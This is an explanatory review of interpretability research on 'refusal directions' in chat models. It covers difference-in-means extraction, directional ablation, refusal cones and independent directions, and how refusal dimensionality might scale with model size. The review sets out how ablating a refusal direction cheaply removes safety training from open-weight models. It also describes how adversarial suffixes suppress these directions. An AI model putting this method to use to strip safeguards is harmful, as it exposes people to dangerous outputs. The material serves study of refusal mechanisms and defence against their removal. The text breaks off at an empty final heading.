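# How the dimensionality of refusal representations changes with language model scale

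## What refusal is and how a direction inside a model is measured

Refusal is when a chat model declines to do what a user asks, usually because the request is harmful. A typical refusal opens with an apology, then says that the model cannot help. Models learn to refuse mostly through deliberate training, and refusal leaves traces in their activations, the numbers a model computes as it turns a prompt into a reply. In 2024 researchers reported that a single direction among those numbers controls refusal. Others have since found several such directions in one model. Researchers still disagree about how many there are and whether the number grows with the size of the model or with the amount of safety training.

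### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a chat model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Post-training covers all later training, and the model learns most of its refusal behavior in this phase.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers pair harmful prompts with safe refusals (Labunets, 2026, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*) and train the model to reproduce each refusal token by token. Preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), for instance, when the model itself has produced both a natural refusal and an unsafe completion for a harmful prompt, the refusal becomes the chosen answer and the unsafe completion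 becomes the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates whole answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely.

Safety data can be a small part of post-training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the post-training mix for Olmo 3, a family of openly documented models, has 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs. Two of the safety datasets in the mix, CoCoNot and WildGuardMix, supply about 60,000 of the examples (3%) and 14,000 of the pairs (9%).

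The effect is large but not steady. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its training stages on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. After supervised fine-tuning the Instruct version was down to 3.0%; preference optimisation then pushed the rate up again, and reinforcement learning brought it to 3.9%. (The measure counts substantive harmful help, so a reply that merely misses the point also passes as safe.)

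The training method also affects how often a model refuses. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used three methods to train the same base models to refuse. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 65.5% of the harmful prompts in the StrongREJECT test. Plain supervised fine-tuning cut that to 34.3%, fine-tuning on examples that also reason about whether the request is safe cut it to 6.7%, and a preference method called ORPO cut it to 1.2%. All three made the model worse at telling dangerous requests from innocent ones that sound dangerous, and its refusal rate on the innocent ones rose from 6.0% to between 34% and 60%. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the training method, because the ORPO run used its own set of 11,179 prompts, while the other two used 20,000, most of them benign.

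### The residual stream

Chat models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. For each token of the text, a transformer carries one long vector (a list of numbers) from layer to layer, and every layer adds its output to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer's work in two steps:

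x̃ = x + Attn(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The attention part (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token. The model's width is the number of coordinates in the residual stream. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports a width of 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

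Researchers look for concepts as directions in this space because of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. An early hint came from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", which suggests that a single direction represents gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong form is false, since the days of the week, for example, are represented on a circle. The weak form is nearly unfalsifiable, because any counterexample can be dismissed as one of the features that aren't directions. The survey recommends tying every claim to one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. It also distinguishes between being able to read a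 feature off the activations with a linear formula and the model using that feature to produce its output, which the literature often conflates. Research on refusal needs to show that the model uses the feature, so it relies on interventions.

### Directions, subspaces and cones

A direction is a vector in the residual stream whose length does not matter and is set to 1 by convention. A coordinate is one of the numbers that make up the vector. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) examines the refusal directions of four models and finds that their coordinates are scattered around zero in a roughly bell-shaped curve, with one to eight outliers per model, so refusal cannot be found by looking for a single coordinate.

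The usual way to find a candidate is the difference-in-means. Researchers record activations on a set of harmful prompts and on a set of harmless ones, average each set, and subtract:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

r alone shows only that the model represents the two kinds of prompt differently. The prompts could differ in topic or tone as well as in whether the model is about to refuse. Researchers test whether the model uses r by changing the activations and observing the replies.

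Directional ablation removes whatever an activation x contains along a direction. With r scaled to length 1, the formula is

x′ = x − (r · x) r

where r · x, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, measures how far x extends along r. Suppose that the residual stream had only three coordinates, with x = (3, 4, 1) and r = (0, 1, 0). Then r · x = 4, and ablation gives (3, 4, 1) − 4 × (0, 1, 0) = (3, 0, 1). Everything at right angles to r survives.

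A subspace is the set of all points reachable by adding multiples of a few directions, and its dimension is the smallest number of directions needed to reach them all. For example, sums of multiples of (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) form a plane, which is a subspace of dimension two. Removing the part of (3, 4, 1) that lies in this plane leaves (3, 0, 0).

These two directions are perpendicular, so ablating one after the other works. With overlapping directions it does not. The same plane is also the span of (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Ablate the first and (3, 0, 1) remains; ablate the second, after scaling it to length 1, and the result is (3, −0.5, 0.5), which still has a part in the plane. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, therefore remove the whole subspace at once:

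P = Vᵀ(VVᵀ)⁺V, x′ = (I − P)x

Here V is a matrix with one direction per row, I is the identity matrix, and the superscript plus marks a generalised inverse, which corrects for overlap between the rows. P projects x onto the subspace. When V has a single row of length 1, the formula reduces to the earlier one.

Activation addition goes the other way and adds a multiple of the direction:

x′ = x + αr

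With α = 2, the example becomes (3, 6, 1). Arditi and colleagues add the unscaled difference-in-means vector, which moves the activations of a harmless prompt toward the average for harmful prompts. If the model then refuses a harmless request, the direction is enough to produce refusal. Wang and colleagues describe ablation as complementary evidence that the direction is necessary, but "necessary" is a little strong because ablating a different direction might also stop refusal. Much of the later dispute about dimensions comes from this possibility. An intervention may also simply break the model. Gibberish is not a refusal, so Wang and colleagues count a success only when the text stays coherent.

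A cone is more restrictive than a subspace, because it admits only sums with non-negative weights. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, define one by perpendicular basis vectors b₁ to b_N:

cone = { λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 }, leaving out the zero vector

With b₁ = (0, 1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 0, 1) as before, the vector (0, 2, 1) lies in their cone, while (0, 2, −1) lies in the plane but outside the cone, which covers only a quarter of the plane. Ablating r gives the same result as ablating −r, but the sign matters a great deal for addition. If adding b₂ makes a model refuse more, adding −b₂ may well make it refuse less. A claim that a model has a two-dimensional cone of refusal directions therefore covers every direction between b₁ and b₂, but not the rest of the plane.

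### How researchers score refusal

The replies from each of these tests have to be scored, and the simplest method is to search for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues give a reply a refusal score of 1 if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and 0 otherwise. Because this score doesn't measure whether the reply is harmful or even makes sense, they add a safety score from a judge model, a second language model that classifies each reply as safe or unsafe. Wollschläger and colleagues use a judge model for harmful requests under ablation and phrase matching for harmless requests under addition.

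Most papers report the result as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers instead of refusing under a stated intervention. Some invert this rate, as *Olmo 3* (2025) does with its "refusal accuracy", so that a higher score is safer.

The success rate depends heavily on which evaluator classifies the replies. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ablated the refusal direction in two models, collected each model's replies to 520 harmful requests, and scored the same replies with eight common evaluators. The success rate ranged from 66.2% to 91.5% for Llama-2 7B and from 65.8% to 97.1% for Llama-3 8B. Seven of the eight evaluators rated Llama-3 higher, while OpenAI's moderation tool rated it slightly lower.

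The evaluators disagree partly about what counts as harm. A joke answer to a request for fake news contains no refusal phrase, so phrase matching counts it as a success, whereas a judge with written criteria may reject it as parody. Other disagreements come from classification errors. The phrase list that Wan and colleagues used includes "never" and "is not", so a fully harmful answer containing either one is counted as a refusal. This probably explains why phrase matching gave lower success rates under ablation than most of the other evaluators. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. On replies from a different attack, one judge's grades from 1 to 5 gave a success rate of 4.6% when a 3 was enough and 1.3% when only a 5 counted. Wan and colleagues checked the evaluators against human labels only for that other attack, so their data can't be used to determine which ablation figure is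 most accurate.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports one human check on a judge. Llama Guard 3 agreed with the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 replies, and in all five errors it labelled a reply compliant that both raters had read as safe. That error rate is tolerable, but a more worrying problem for comparisons is that changing the judge can reverse the order of the models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that succeeded on 24% of prompts against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but on 64% and 36%, respectively, under a ChatGPT judge. If a small model scores 70% in one paper and a large model 90% in another, the gap may come entirely from the scoring.

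### What "scale" can mean

People usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Several other things tend to grow along with it, and they do not grow in step. The OLMo 2 family, as Walsh and colleagues document it, shows how uneven this can be:

| Parameters | Layers | Width | Training tokens before post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 4.05 trillion |
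| 13 billion | 40 | 5,120 | 5.6 trillion |
| 32 billion | 64 | 5,120 | 6.6 trillion |

The 13- and 32-billion-parameter models have residual streams of the same width. If refusal took up more dimensions in the larger model, a wider residual stream could not be the reason, but more layers or training text could.

A model's width, the number of coordinates in its residual stream, affects how refusal dimensions are counted. No subspace can have more dimensions than this number, but the limit is so high that it hardly matters in practice. Even random directions become nearly perpendicular in a space with many coordinates, a subtler problem that Lee and colleagues mention in connection with other concepts. Finding several nearly perpendicular refusal directions in a wide model is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the model has several separate mechanisms.

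Scale can also mean the amount of post-training, which is the hardest sense to quantify. More post-training could mean more examples, more stages, more varied refusals, or a stronger method on the same data. Post-training also differs between model families. The 13 models in Arditi and colleagues' study range from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, but they come from five families. The Llama and Gemma models learned to refuse through preference optimisation, and the Qwen and Yi models through fine-tuning alone. Models with identical post-training can still refuse differently. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) gave the same post-training to two branches of a model that differed only in the last stretch of their pretraining data. Both learned the new task equally well, but they refused harmful prompts at different rates.

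### The question

It is unclear whether refusal occupies more dimensions in larger models, or in models with more safety training. A larger model can draw finer distinctions between kinds of harm, and might keep a separate route to refusal for each. But nearly all refusals begin with the same few words, and training toward the same opening may push the activations in the same direction whatever the size of the model. Recent findings do not even agree on whether refusal needs more than one dimension. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) reports multi-dimensional refusal subspaces in Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, while Wang and colleagues find one direction sufficient for refusals of harmful requests in the two models they tested, one of them a Qwen 2.5.

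Anyone with a model's weights can modify its activations, so if a single direction controls refusal, subtracting it disables refusal, however extensive the safety training was. In a small OLMo 2 model, Labunets found that ablating a single direction weakened refusal less when refusal was spread more widely over the activation space. If refusal naturally spreads more widely in larger models, they would be less vulnerable to this attack. Otherwise, refusal would be as easy to remove from the most capable open models as from small ones.

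## The evidence that one direction controls refusal

Arditi and colleagues presented the single-direction result at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the April 2024 post that previewed the paper, they describe first searching for the refusal "circuit", the particular neurons and attention heads that make a model refuse. They found its rough outlines but learned little from them, so they tried the simpler hypothesis that many kinds of harmful prompts produce the same feature partway through the model, and that the model refuses whenever that feature is present. If so, erasing the feature should stop refusals, and injecting it should cause them.

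The preview post credits Zou and colleagues with earlier work on injecting a direction. In 2023, they added a "harmfulness" direction to Vicuna 13B, which raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. Earlier attempts to erase refusal had been less successful. Rimsky and colleagues had found a direction that changed a model's multiple-choice answers about refusing, but steering against it did not stop the model from refusing in ordinary conversation.

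### How the study chose its direction

The 13 chat models had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters and included four from the Qwen family, three from Llama-2, and two each from Yi, Gemma and Llama-3. For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then chose among them using another 32 of each. The harmful prompts came from existing safety test sets such as AdvBench, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

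They recorded the residual stream at every layer for each token that the chat format places between the user's request and the reply. At these tokens, the model has read the whole request but has not started to reply. Each combination of layer and token position gave one candidate direction, the difference-in-means of the activations recorded there.

Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such positions, which makes 160 candidates. The study kept one per model: the candidate whose ablation did most to suppress refusal on the harmful validation prompts, provided that it passed some further checks. Adding it had to make the model refuse harmless prompts. Ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged. And it could not come from the last layers, where a direction may stand for little more than the opening words of a refusal. (That worry is a real one, since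 the selection scored candidates by how likely the reply was to begin with a typical refusal token such as "I".)

Wollschläger and colleagues showed why these checks matter when they repeated the procedure on newer models. In many of these models, especially the Qwen 2.5 family, most of the difference-in-means candidates had side effects too large to be usable. The published direction for each model is the best of many candidates.

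### The results of removing and adding it

For the ablation test, Arditi and colleagues took 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, which covers ten categories, including disinformation, fraud, malware and physical harm. They removed the chosen direction from the residual stream at every layer and every token. The models refused nearly all of these prompts before the intervention but answered most of them after it. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies containing a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, while the share rated safe by the judge model fell from 97% to 15%. So at least 14 of the 100 replies were rated safe even though they contained no refusal phrase.

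The addition test used 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca. Adding the vector only at the layer it came from made the models refuse requests they normally answer. In one example from the preview post, Gemma 7B declines to list five books about machine learning because doing so would be "unethical and potentially harmful".

The paper required every candidate direction to induce refusal on the validation prompts, so its success on the test prompts is partly a product of the selection. For the earlier post, the researchers selected directions only for their effect when ablated, yet those directions also induced refusal. The post is therefore a better test of whether the same direction can both suppress and induce refusal.

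Arditi and colleagues then tested whether ablation had damaged the models' general abilities. Scores barely changed on MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). Llama-3 70B, for instance, went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where accuracy fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. They point out that many of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

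Some of the loss on TruthfulQA came from the choice of vector, although that explanation suggests the loss is an unavoidable part of removing refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to train a different refusal direction, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless prompts. Across seven models, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points, while ablating the trained direction lowered them by 1.8 to 4.4 points, a drop that was 40% smaller on average. Ablating the trained direction suppressed refusal about as well, so the difference-in-means direction must encode something besides refusal.

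### Why the method can only return one direction

The difference-in-means of two groups is always a single vector, however many dimensions refusal has. Mathematically it is a natural choice. Suppose that a share p of the prompts is harmful, and write z = 1 for harmful and z = 0 for harmless. The covariance between the activations and this label is

Cov(x, z) = p(1 − p) × (mean on harmful − mean on harmless)

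so everything that a linear formula can use to tell the groups apart on average lies along one line. EleutherAI's *diff in means* gives the consequence: to erase all linearly available information about a two-way concept, it is both necessary and sufficient to neutralise this direction. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same point about LEACE, a standard erasure method that, with two groups, removes at most one direction (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026). With more groups there are more differences between means, and a linear eraser may need to remove more directions.

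Two groups of activations can still differ after their averages have been matched, because one can be more spread out than the other. *MANCE* (2026), a paper on concept erasure, reports that nonlinear classifiers can recover a concept from such differences in spread, and its method removes two more directions to deal with them. Erasure results alone can't show whether a model uses this leftover information to refuse.

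Averaging also hides what is specific to one kind of harm. Suppose harmful prompts fall into ten equally common categories, and each prompt shifts the activations by a shared vector c plus a category vector of the same length, with all eleven vectors perpendicular to each other. Averaging scales each category vector to a tenth of its length, so the difference-in-means has a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with c (1 would mean the same direction). It therefore looks almost identical to c, even though half of what distinguishes a given harmful prompt is specific to its category.

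Ablating c in this imaginary model would leave each category's own vector almost intact, so the model would still refuse if those vectors were enough to trigger refusal by themselves. Under ablation, the 13 real models mostly stopped refusing across ten categories of harm, so whatever else distinguished those prompts was usually too weak to produce a refusal alone.

The preview post also presents evidence for a one-dimensional representation from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Harmful and harmless prompts separated along the first component alone, and after a certain layer this component became identical to the difference-in-means. This evidence is not as strong as the researchers say, because any two groups whose averages lie far apart relative to the spread within each group will look this way, whether or not the model has other ways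 to refuse.

### Necessary, sufficient and unique

"Mediated by a single direction" can mean that one direction is enough to switch refusal off and on, or that no other direction can. Arditi and colleagues tested only the first claim. They ranked candidate directions and kept the best one, without looking for a second that also worked.

A toy model shows how a second direction could exist. The model refuses whenever a + b exceeds 1.5, where a and b are two coordinates of its residual stream. Harmful prompts have a = b = 1 and harmless ones have a = b = 0. Removing a from a harmful prompt lowers the sum to 1, so the model answers. Adding 2 to a on a harmless prompt makes the model refuse. The direction of a therefore passes both tests, and by symmetry so does the direction of b, although the two are perpendicular. The difference-in-means, (1, 1), also passes, and a search that stopped there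 would report a single direction. That would not be clearly wrong, because the model uses only the sum, so several directions can pass the tests even when there is one mechanism.

Successful ablation shows that, for most of the prompts tested, the models had no second route to refusal that lay outside the ablated direction and was enough by itself. Such a route would have kept working after the ablation, and the refusal rate would have stayed high. Refusal could still depend on several directions working together, as in the toy model. The directions could also work in sequence, with an early layer writing one that a later layer turns into another, so that removing any of them would stop the refusal.

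There is some evidence that Llama-2 has a backup mechanism for refusal. Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in the 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. The attack success rate was 79.9% without the model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but only 22.6% with it. That system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content. A plausible reading is that a model without its refusal direction can still follow this instruction by some other route. The preview post mentions an earlier finding that fits this reading. Zheng and colleagues found that system prompts shift activations along a different direction from the one separating harmful from harmless prompts, with a more direct effect on whether the model refused.

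The chosen direction could be an artefact that affects refusal when researchers intervene on it but that the model never otherwise uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) describes how this can happen. Suppose that one coordinate is 1 on harmful prompts and −1 on harmless ones, but no later layer uses it. A second coordinate is 0 on every prompt, but the model would refuse if it ever rose. Adding (1, 1) to a harmless activation (−1, 0) gives (0, 1), so the model refuses through a pathway that is normally dormant. The direction (1, 1) looks like a refusal direction because it correlates with harm and causes refusal, but the correlation comes from the first coordinate and the refusal from the second.

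The difference-in-means is fairly well protected against this. In the example it is (2, 0), because the dormant coordinate has the same average in both groups and cancels. A direction found by optimising directly for refusal lacks this protection. Arditi and colleagues also link the refusal direction to the model's behaviour when nobody edits its activations, though this evidence comes from one adversarial suffix in one small model, Qwen 1.8B. An adversarial suffix is a string of odd-looking text that gets a model to comply when appended to a harmful request. The suffix sharply reduced how strongly the refusal direction was expressed, while random text of the same length did not.

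Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) raise a broader objection in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Some changes to the residual stream have little or no effect on later layers. If v steers the model and v₀ is one of these changes, then adding v + v₀ has the same effect as adding v, so we cannot tell from behaviour which is the "true" vector. They steered five traits, such as politeness and formality, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and found that adding a random perpendicular vector to v made a negligible difference on average.

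The mathematical point is sound, but it weakens the refusal result less than it seems to. All these equivalent vectors work through the same v, so they aren't additional mechanisms. Ablation can also distinguish them. For the activation (3, 4, 1) from the previous section, with refusal along (0, 1, 0), adding (0, 1, 1) works exactly as well as adding (0, 1, 0) if later layers ignore the third coordinate. But ablating (0, 1, 0) removes the whole refusal component, while ablating (0, 1, 1), scaled to length 1, gives (3, 1.5, −1.5), which leaves more than a third of it. Venkatesh and Kurapath didn't test refusal or ablation.

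Some of their evidence is also hard to interpret. They found that vectors extracted by two methods had similar effects even when the vectors pointed more than 120 degrees apart. They didn't compare the steered models with an unsteered one, so this could mean either that many directions control the trait or that neither vector did much.

### What the authors themselves left open

Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof that each model they tried has such a direction. Their method for finding it relies on several heuristics and is probably not the best. They warn that the result may not hold for untested models, particularly larger models, proprietary models and future models trained differently. They used several measures of whether a chat model remains coherent because they consider every available measure flawed.

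They also make no claim about what the direction represents. The name "refusal direction" describes what it does, and the preview post says that it might really stand for "harm" or "danger", or for something with no simple interpretation. Later work justified this doubt. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues extracted one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal at different tokens of the same prompt. The summary adds that they found some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Comparing harmful with harmless prompts can easily mix the two directions, because harmfulness and refusal nearly always occur together in a well-trained chat model.

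### Why the result looked like a sign of brittle safety training

The paper concludes that current safety fine-tuning is brittle. Removing one direction from Llama-3 8B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream undid most of its refusal training and left its other abilities nearly intact. The same happened in all five model families, although their developers had trained them to refuse in different ways. Arditi and colleagues estimate that the procedure costs less than five dollars of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. If safety training had changed how a model understands requests in general, removing it would probably cost more.

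The edit is broader than "one direction" suggests because it applies at every layer and to every token. It also requires access to the model's weights, so the result is weak evidence of how well refusal holds up against someone who can only type prompts. Open models were already easy to strip of their safeguards. According to the preview post, publishing would add no new risk because others had already done this by fine-tuning on harmful examples, and the base versions of all the models in the study, which had not been trained to refuse, were public.

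One of the project's supervisors has since revised part of that judgement in a comment published with the post. He had expected anyone who wanted a model without refusals to fine-tune one, but the new technique became popular because it was easier and cheaper. About 5,000 models on Hugging Face now have names indicating that they were made with an adapted version of it. He still thinks models without refusals would have appeared anyway. He was also surprised by how much attention the paper got, because at the time he considered it "standard wisdom" that most concepts in a language model are single directions.

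## Cones of refusal directions and independent mechanisms

The difference-in-means method cannot show whether other directions work too. Wollschläger and colleagues (ICML 2025) specified what a refusal direction should do, then searched for vectors that do it. They found many in each model, including cones of them, and concluded that "multiple distinct mechanisms drive refusal behavior". The evidence for the cones is good, but the evidence for separate mechanisms is weaker, partly because a model with only one mechanism could also have a cone.

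### Training a direction

Wollschläger and colleagues require two properties of a refusal direction. Monotonic scaling means that the model refuses more often as they add more of the direction to its activations, and less often as they subtract more. Surgical ablation means that removing the direction makes the model answer harmful prompts it used to refuse, without changing its behaviour on harmless prompts.

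To find such a vector r, they start from a random one and improve it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the vector so as to reduce a penalty called the loss. The model's own weights stay fixed. The loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

ablation term = −log P(target answer), on a harmful prompt with r ablated

addition term = −log P(target refusal), on a harmless prompt with r added

retain term = KL(normal predictions, predictions with r ablated), on a harmless prompt

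P is the probability the model gives a target text, so the ablation and addition terms fall as the model becomes more likely to produce the targets. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. Training adds r at a single strength, so no term tests monotonic scaling directly. The researchers checked this scaling afterwards in Gemma 2 2B.

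The target texts are the model's own replies, generated while the researchers ablate or add the difference-in-means direction. Models word their refusals and answers differently, so targets written by another model might fit badly. But using these replies also means that every direction is trained to reproduce what the difference-in-means direction already does.

The ablation and addition terms both matter. In Llama-3 8B, ablating directions trained on a reasonable mix of the two gave attack success rates above 80%, while ablating a direction trained on the addition term alone gave about 20%. This last direction was trained only to induce refusal, and the model mostly kept refusing without it. A direction's ability to induce refusal is therefore poor evidence that it is necessary for refusal.

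A single trained direction is about as effective as the difference-in-means direction. In each of seven models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, ablating the two directions gave attack success rates within 2.3 percentage points of each other on JailbreakBench. When the researchers subtracted the directions instead of ablating them, the trained one did somewhat better, averaging 69.9% against 65.9%, although no term in its training loss rewards subtraction.

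The trained direction's clearer gain is in precision, as its smaller drop on TruthfulQA showed. In Gemma 2 2B, adding it also gave an equal or better balance between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. In Qwen 2.5 3B, giving the retain term more weight at first reduced side effects with little downside, but beyond a certain point the trained direction stopped suppressing refusal.

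### From one direction to a cone

Wollschläger and colleagues use the same training to look for N directions at once. They train N perpendicular unit vectors as a basis and require both properties of every direction in the cone these vectors span, meaning every sum of the vectors with non-negative coefficients. The vectors must be perpendicular because training could otherwise return nearly the same vector N times.

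The toy model from the previous section shows why the coefficients can't be negative. It refuses whenever a + b exceeds 1.5, and harmful prompts have a = b = 1. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both control refusal, and so does every non-negative mix of them. Their difference, (1, −1), has no effect on refusal. Adding it raises a and lowers b by the same amount, so the sum doesn't change. Ablating it from (1, 1) removes nothing, because the two vectors are perpendicular. Requiring non-negative coefficients keeps this direction out of the cone, even though it lies in the plane through the two basis vectors.

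At each training step, the researchers compute the loss on the basis vectors and on random vectors from inside the cone. They need the random vectors because a transformer is nonlinear, so two directions that work separately may fail when mixed. They draw these vectors evenly from all the length-1 vectors in the cone, because averaging the basis vectors with random weights and rescaling would favour some regions. The loss includes the basis vectors separately because they form the edges of the cone, where performance tends to fail first.

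To test a finished cone, the researchers drew 256 directions from it, ablated each in turn and measured the attack success rate. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

The reported figure of up to five dimensions depends partly on a judgement about how many weak directions to tolerate in a cone. The method returns as many basis vectors as the researchers ask for, and if no basis fully passes their checks, they keep the one whose sampled directions work best. The weakest sampled directions become much less effective as dimensions are added, although this decline is smaller in the larger Qwen 2.5 models than in the small ones. In Gemma 2 2B the decline is steep at five dimensions, and the researchers treat four as that model's limit.

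They also tested this limit by trying several sampled directions on each harmful prompt and keeping the most successful reply. The attack success rate rose with the cone's dimension up to four, then levelled off. Because more attempts would raise the rate anyway, they gave a single trained direction the same number of attempts, with randomness in the model's word choice. The four-dimensional cone did better with few attempts, which suggests that its directions succeed on somewhat different prompts. As the number of attempts grew large, the randomness mattered more than the choice of direction.

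The researchers take the plateau to mean that Gemma 2 2B doesn't support a five-dimensional cone. It could also mean that gradient descent failed to find one, and their data can't separate the two explanations.

Inducing refusal was much easier than suppressing it. In the Qwen 2.5 models, adding nearly any of the sampled directions made the model refuse harmless requests, even in cones where ablating many of the directions only weakly suppressed refusal. Measuring cone dimension by addition alone would therefore give higher dimensions for the same models.

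### How a single mechanism can fill a cone

Suppose that a model reads refusal off one direction w, of length 1, and that a harmful prompt puts a signal of size s along it. Let c be the cosine similarity between w and another direction r. Adding αr raises the signal by αc. Ablating r leaves

s(1 − c²)

so it removes a share c² of the signal. In the toy model, w points along (1, 1) and the direction of a has c² = ½. Removing a cuts the signal in half, which is more than enough to stop the refusal.

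N perpendicular directions can each have c² = 1/N, and every non-negative mix of them lies at least as close to w as they do. If removing a fifth of the signal is enough to stop a refusal, this model has a five-dimensional refusal cone, even though its decision depends on a single number. The cone would also resemble those found in real models. Directions at its edges would be the weakest, and they would weaken further with each added dimension because each basis vector would remove a smaller share of the signal.

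We therefore can't determine how many mechanisms a model has from its cones alone. The results of Wang and colleagues also fit a model with one mechanism and many usable directions. In Qwen2.5-3B, they obtained sets of directions in three ways. All three sets controlled safety refusals well, but adding more directions to any of them helped little.

### Perpendicular directions can still interact

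Ablating a direction leaves perpendicular components unchanged at that layer but can change them at later layers. For example, in a residual stream with two coordinates, a harmful prompt might give (2, 0), and the next layer might add the first coordinate to the second, making (2, 2). If researchers ablate (1, 0) before that layer, the activations become (0, 0) and the layer adds 0 to the second coordinate. The component along (0, 1) is then 0 instead of 2, even though (0, 1) is perpendicular to the ablated direction.

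Wollschläger and colleagues tested in real models whether ablating one refusal direction weakens another that is perpendicular to it. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, then ran 128 harmful prompts through Gemma 2 2B and measured the cosine similarity between the activations and each direction at every layer. Ablating the trained direction weakened the difference-in-means direction in later layers, and ablating the difference-in-means direction weakened the trained one. Other models also showed interactions between perpendicular refusal directions. Ablating a new direction may therefore suppress refusal only because it also weakens the old one.

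To exclude such cases, they define a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions r and v meet it if, at every layer in a chosen set,

cos(x, r) = cos(x with v ablated, r)

cos(x, v) = cos(x with r ablated, v)

The ablated activations carry forward, so each layer computes its output from the already edited output of the layer before. This lets the condition catch effects that build up through the network. (Ablation also shortens x, which changes its cosines slightly even without any interaction, but this should matter little in a vector with thousands of coordinates.)

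A trained vector cannot be expected to satisfy the equations exactly, so the researchers add a fourth term to the loss, the squared difference between the two sides of each equation. This term excludes the last layers, where it would restrict the model's output too much. Two directions that meet this condition may therefore still interact just before the model produces its output.

### How many independent directions the search found

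The researchers trained five directions in sequence, making each independent of the difference-in-means direction and of all the earlier ones. Ablating any of them suppressed refusal clearly more often than ablating a random vector, but the attack success rate declined from one direction to the next. Some of this decline probably reflects the difficulty of the search, since each new direction has to satisfy more conditions. Results also varied so much between training runs that the researchers trained several candidates for each direction and kept the best. Another possible reason for the decline is that a model has only a few such directions.

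Ablating the directions together worked better than ablating them separately. In Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose with each added direction, passed that of the difference-in-means direction at four, and rose little after that. As a control, ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers together worked no better than ablating one. The researchers take this as evidence that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal.

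Additive effects are weaker evidence for independent mechanisms than they seem. If refusal depends only on the signal along one direction w, two perpendicular directions that each remove a fifth of that signal remove two fifths together, so their effects add even though there is only one mechanism. A single mechanism could also explain the failure of the extra difference-in-means directions, since they may all remove much the same part of the signal.

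The researchers also tested whether a user's prompt can affect these directions. They optimised adversarial suffixes to get an affirmative reply and weaken the first independent direction. The suffixes greatly reduced how strongly the activations expressed that direction, and they got past the model's refusal 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. (Ablating the difference-in-means direction succeeded 53% to 80% of the time across the seven models.) Since a prompt can weaken the independent direction, that direction is less likely to be an artefact of editing activations. But the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the direction on ordinary harmful prompts, because the researchers built the suffixes to suppress it.

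### What independence shows about mechanisms

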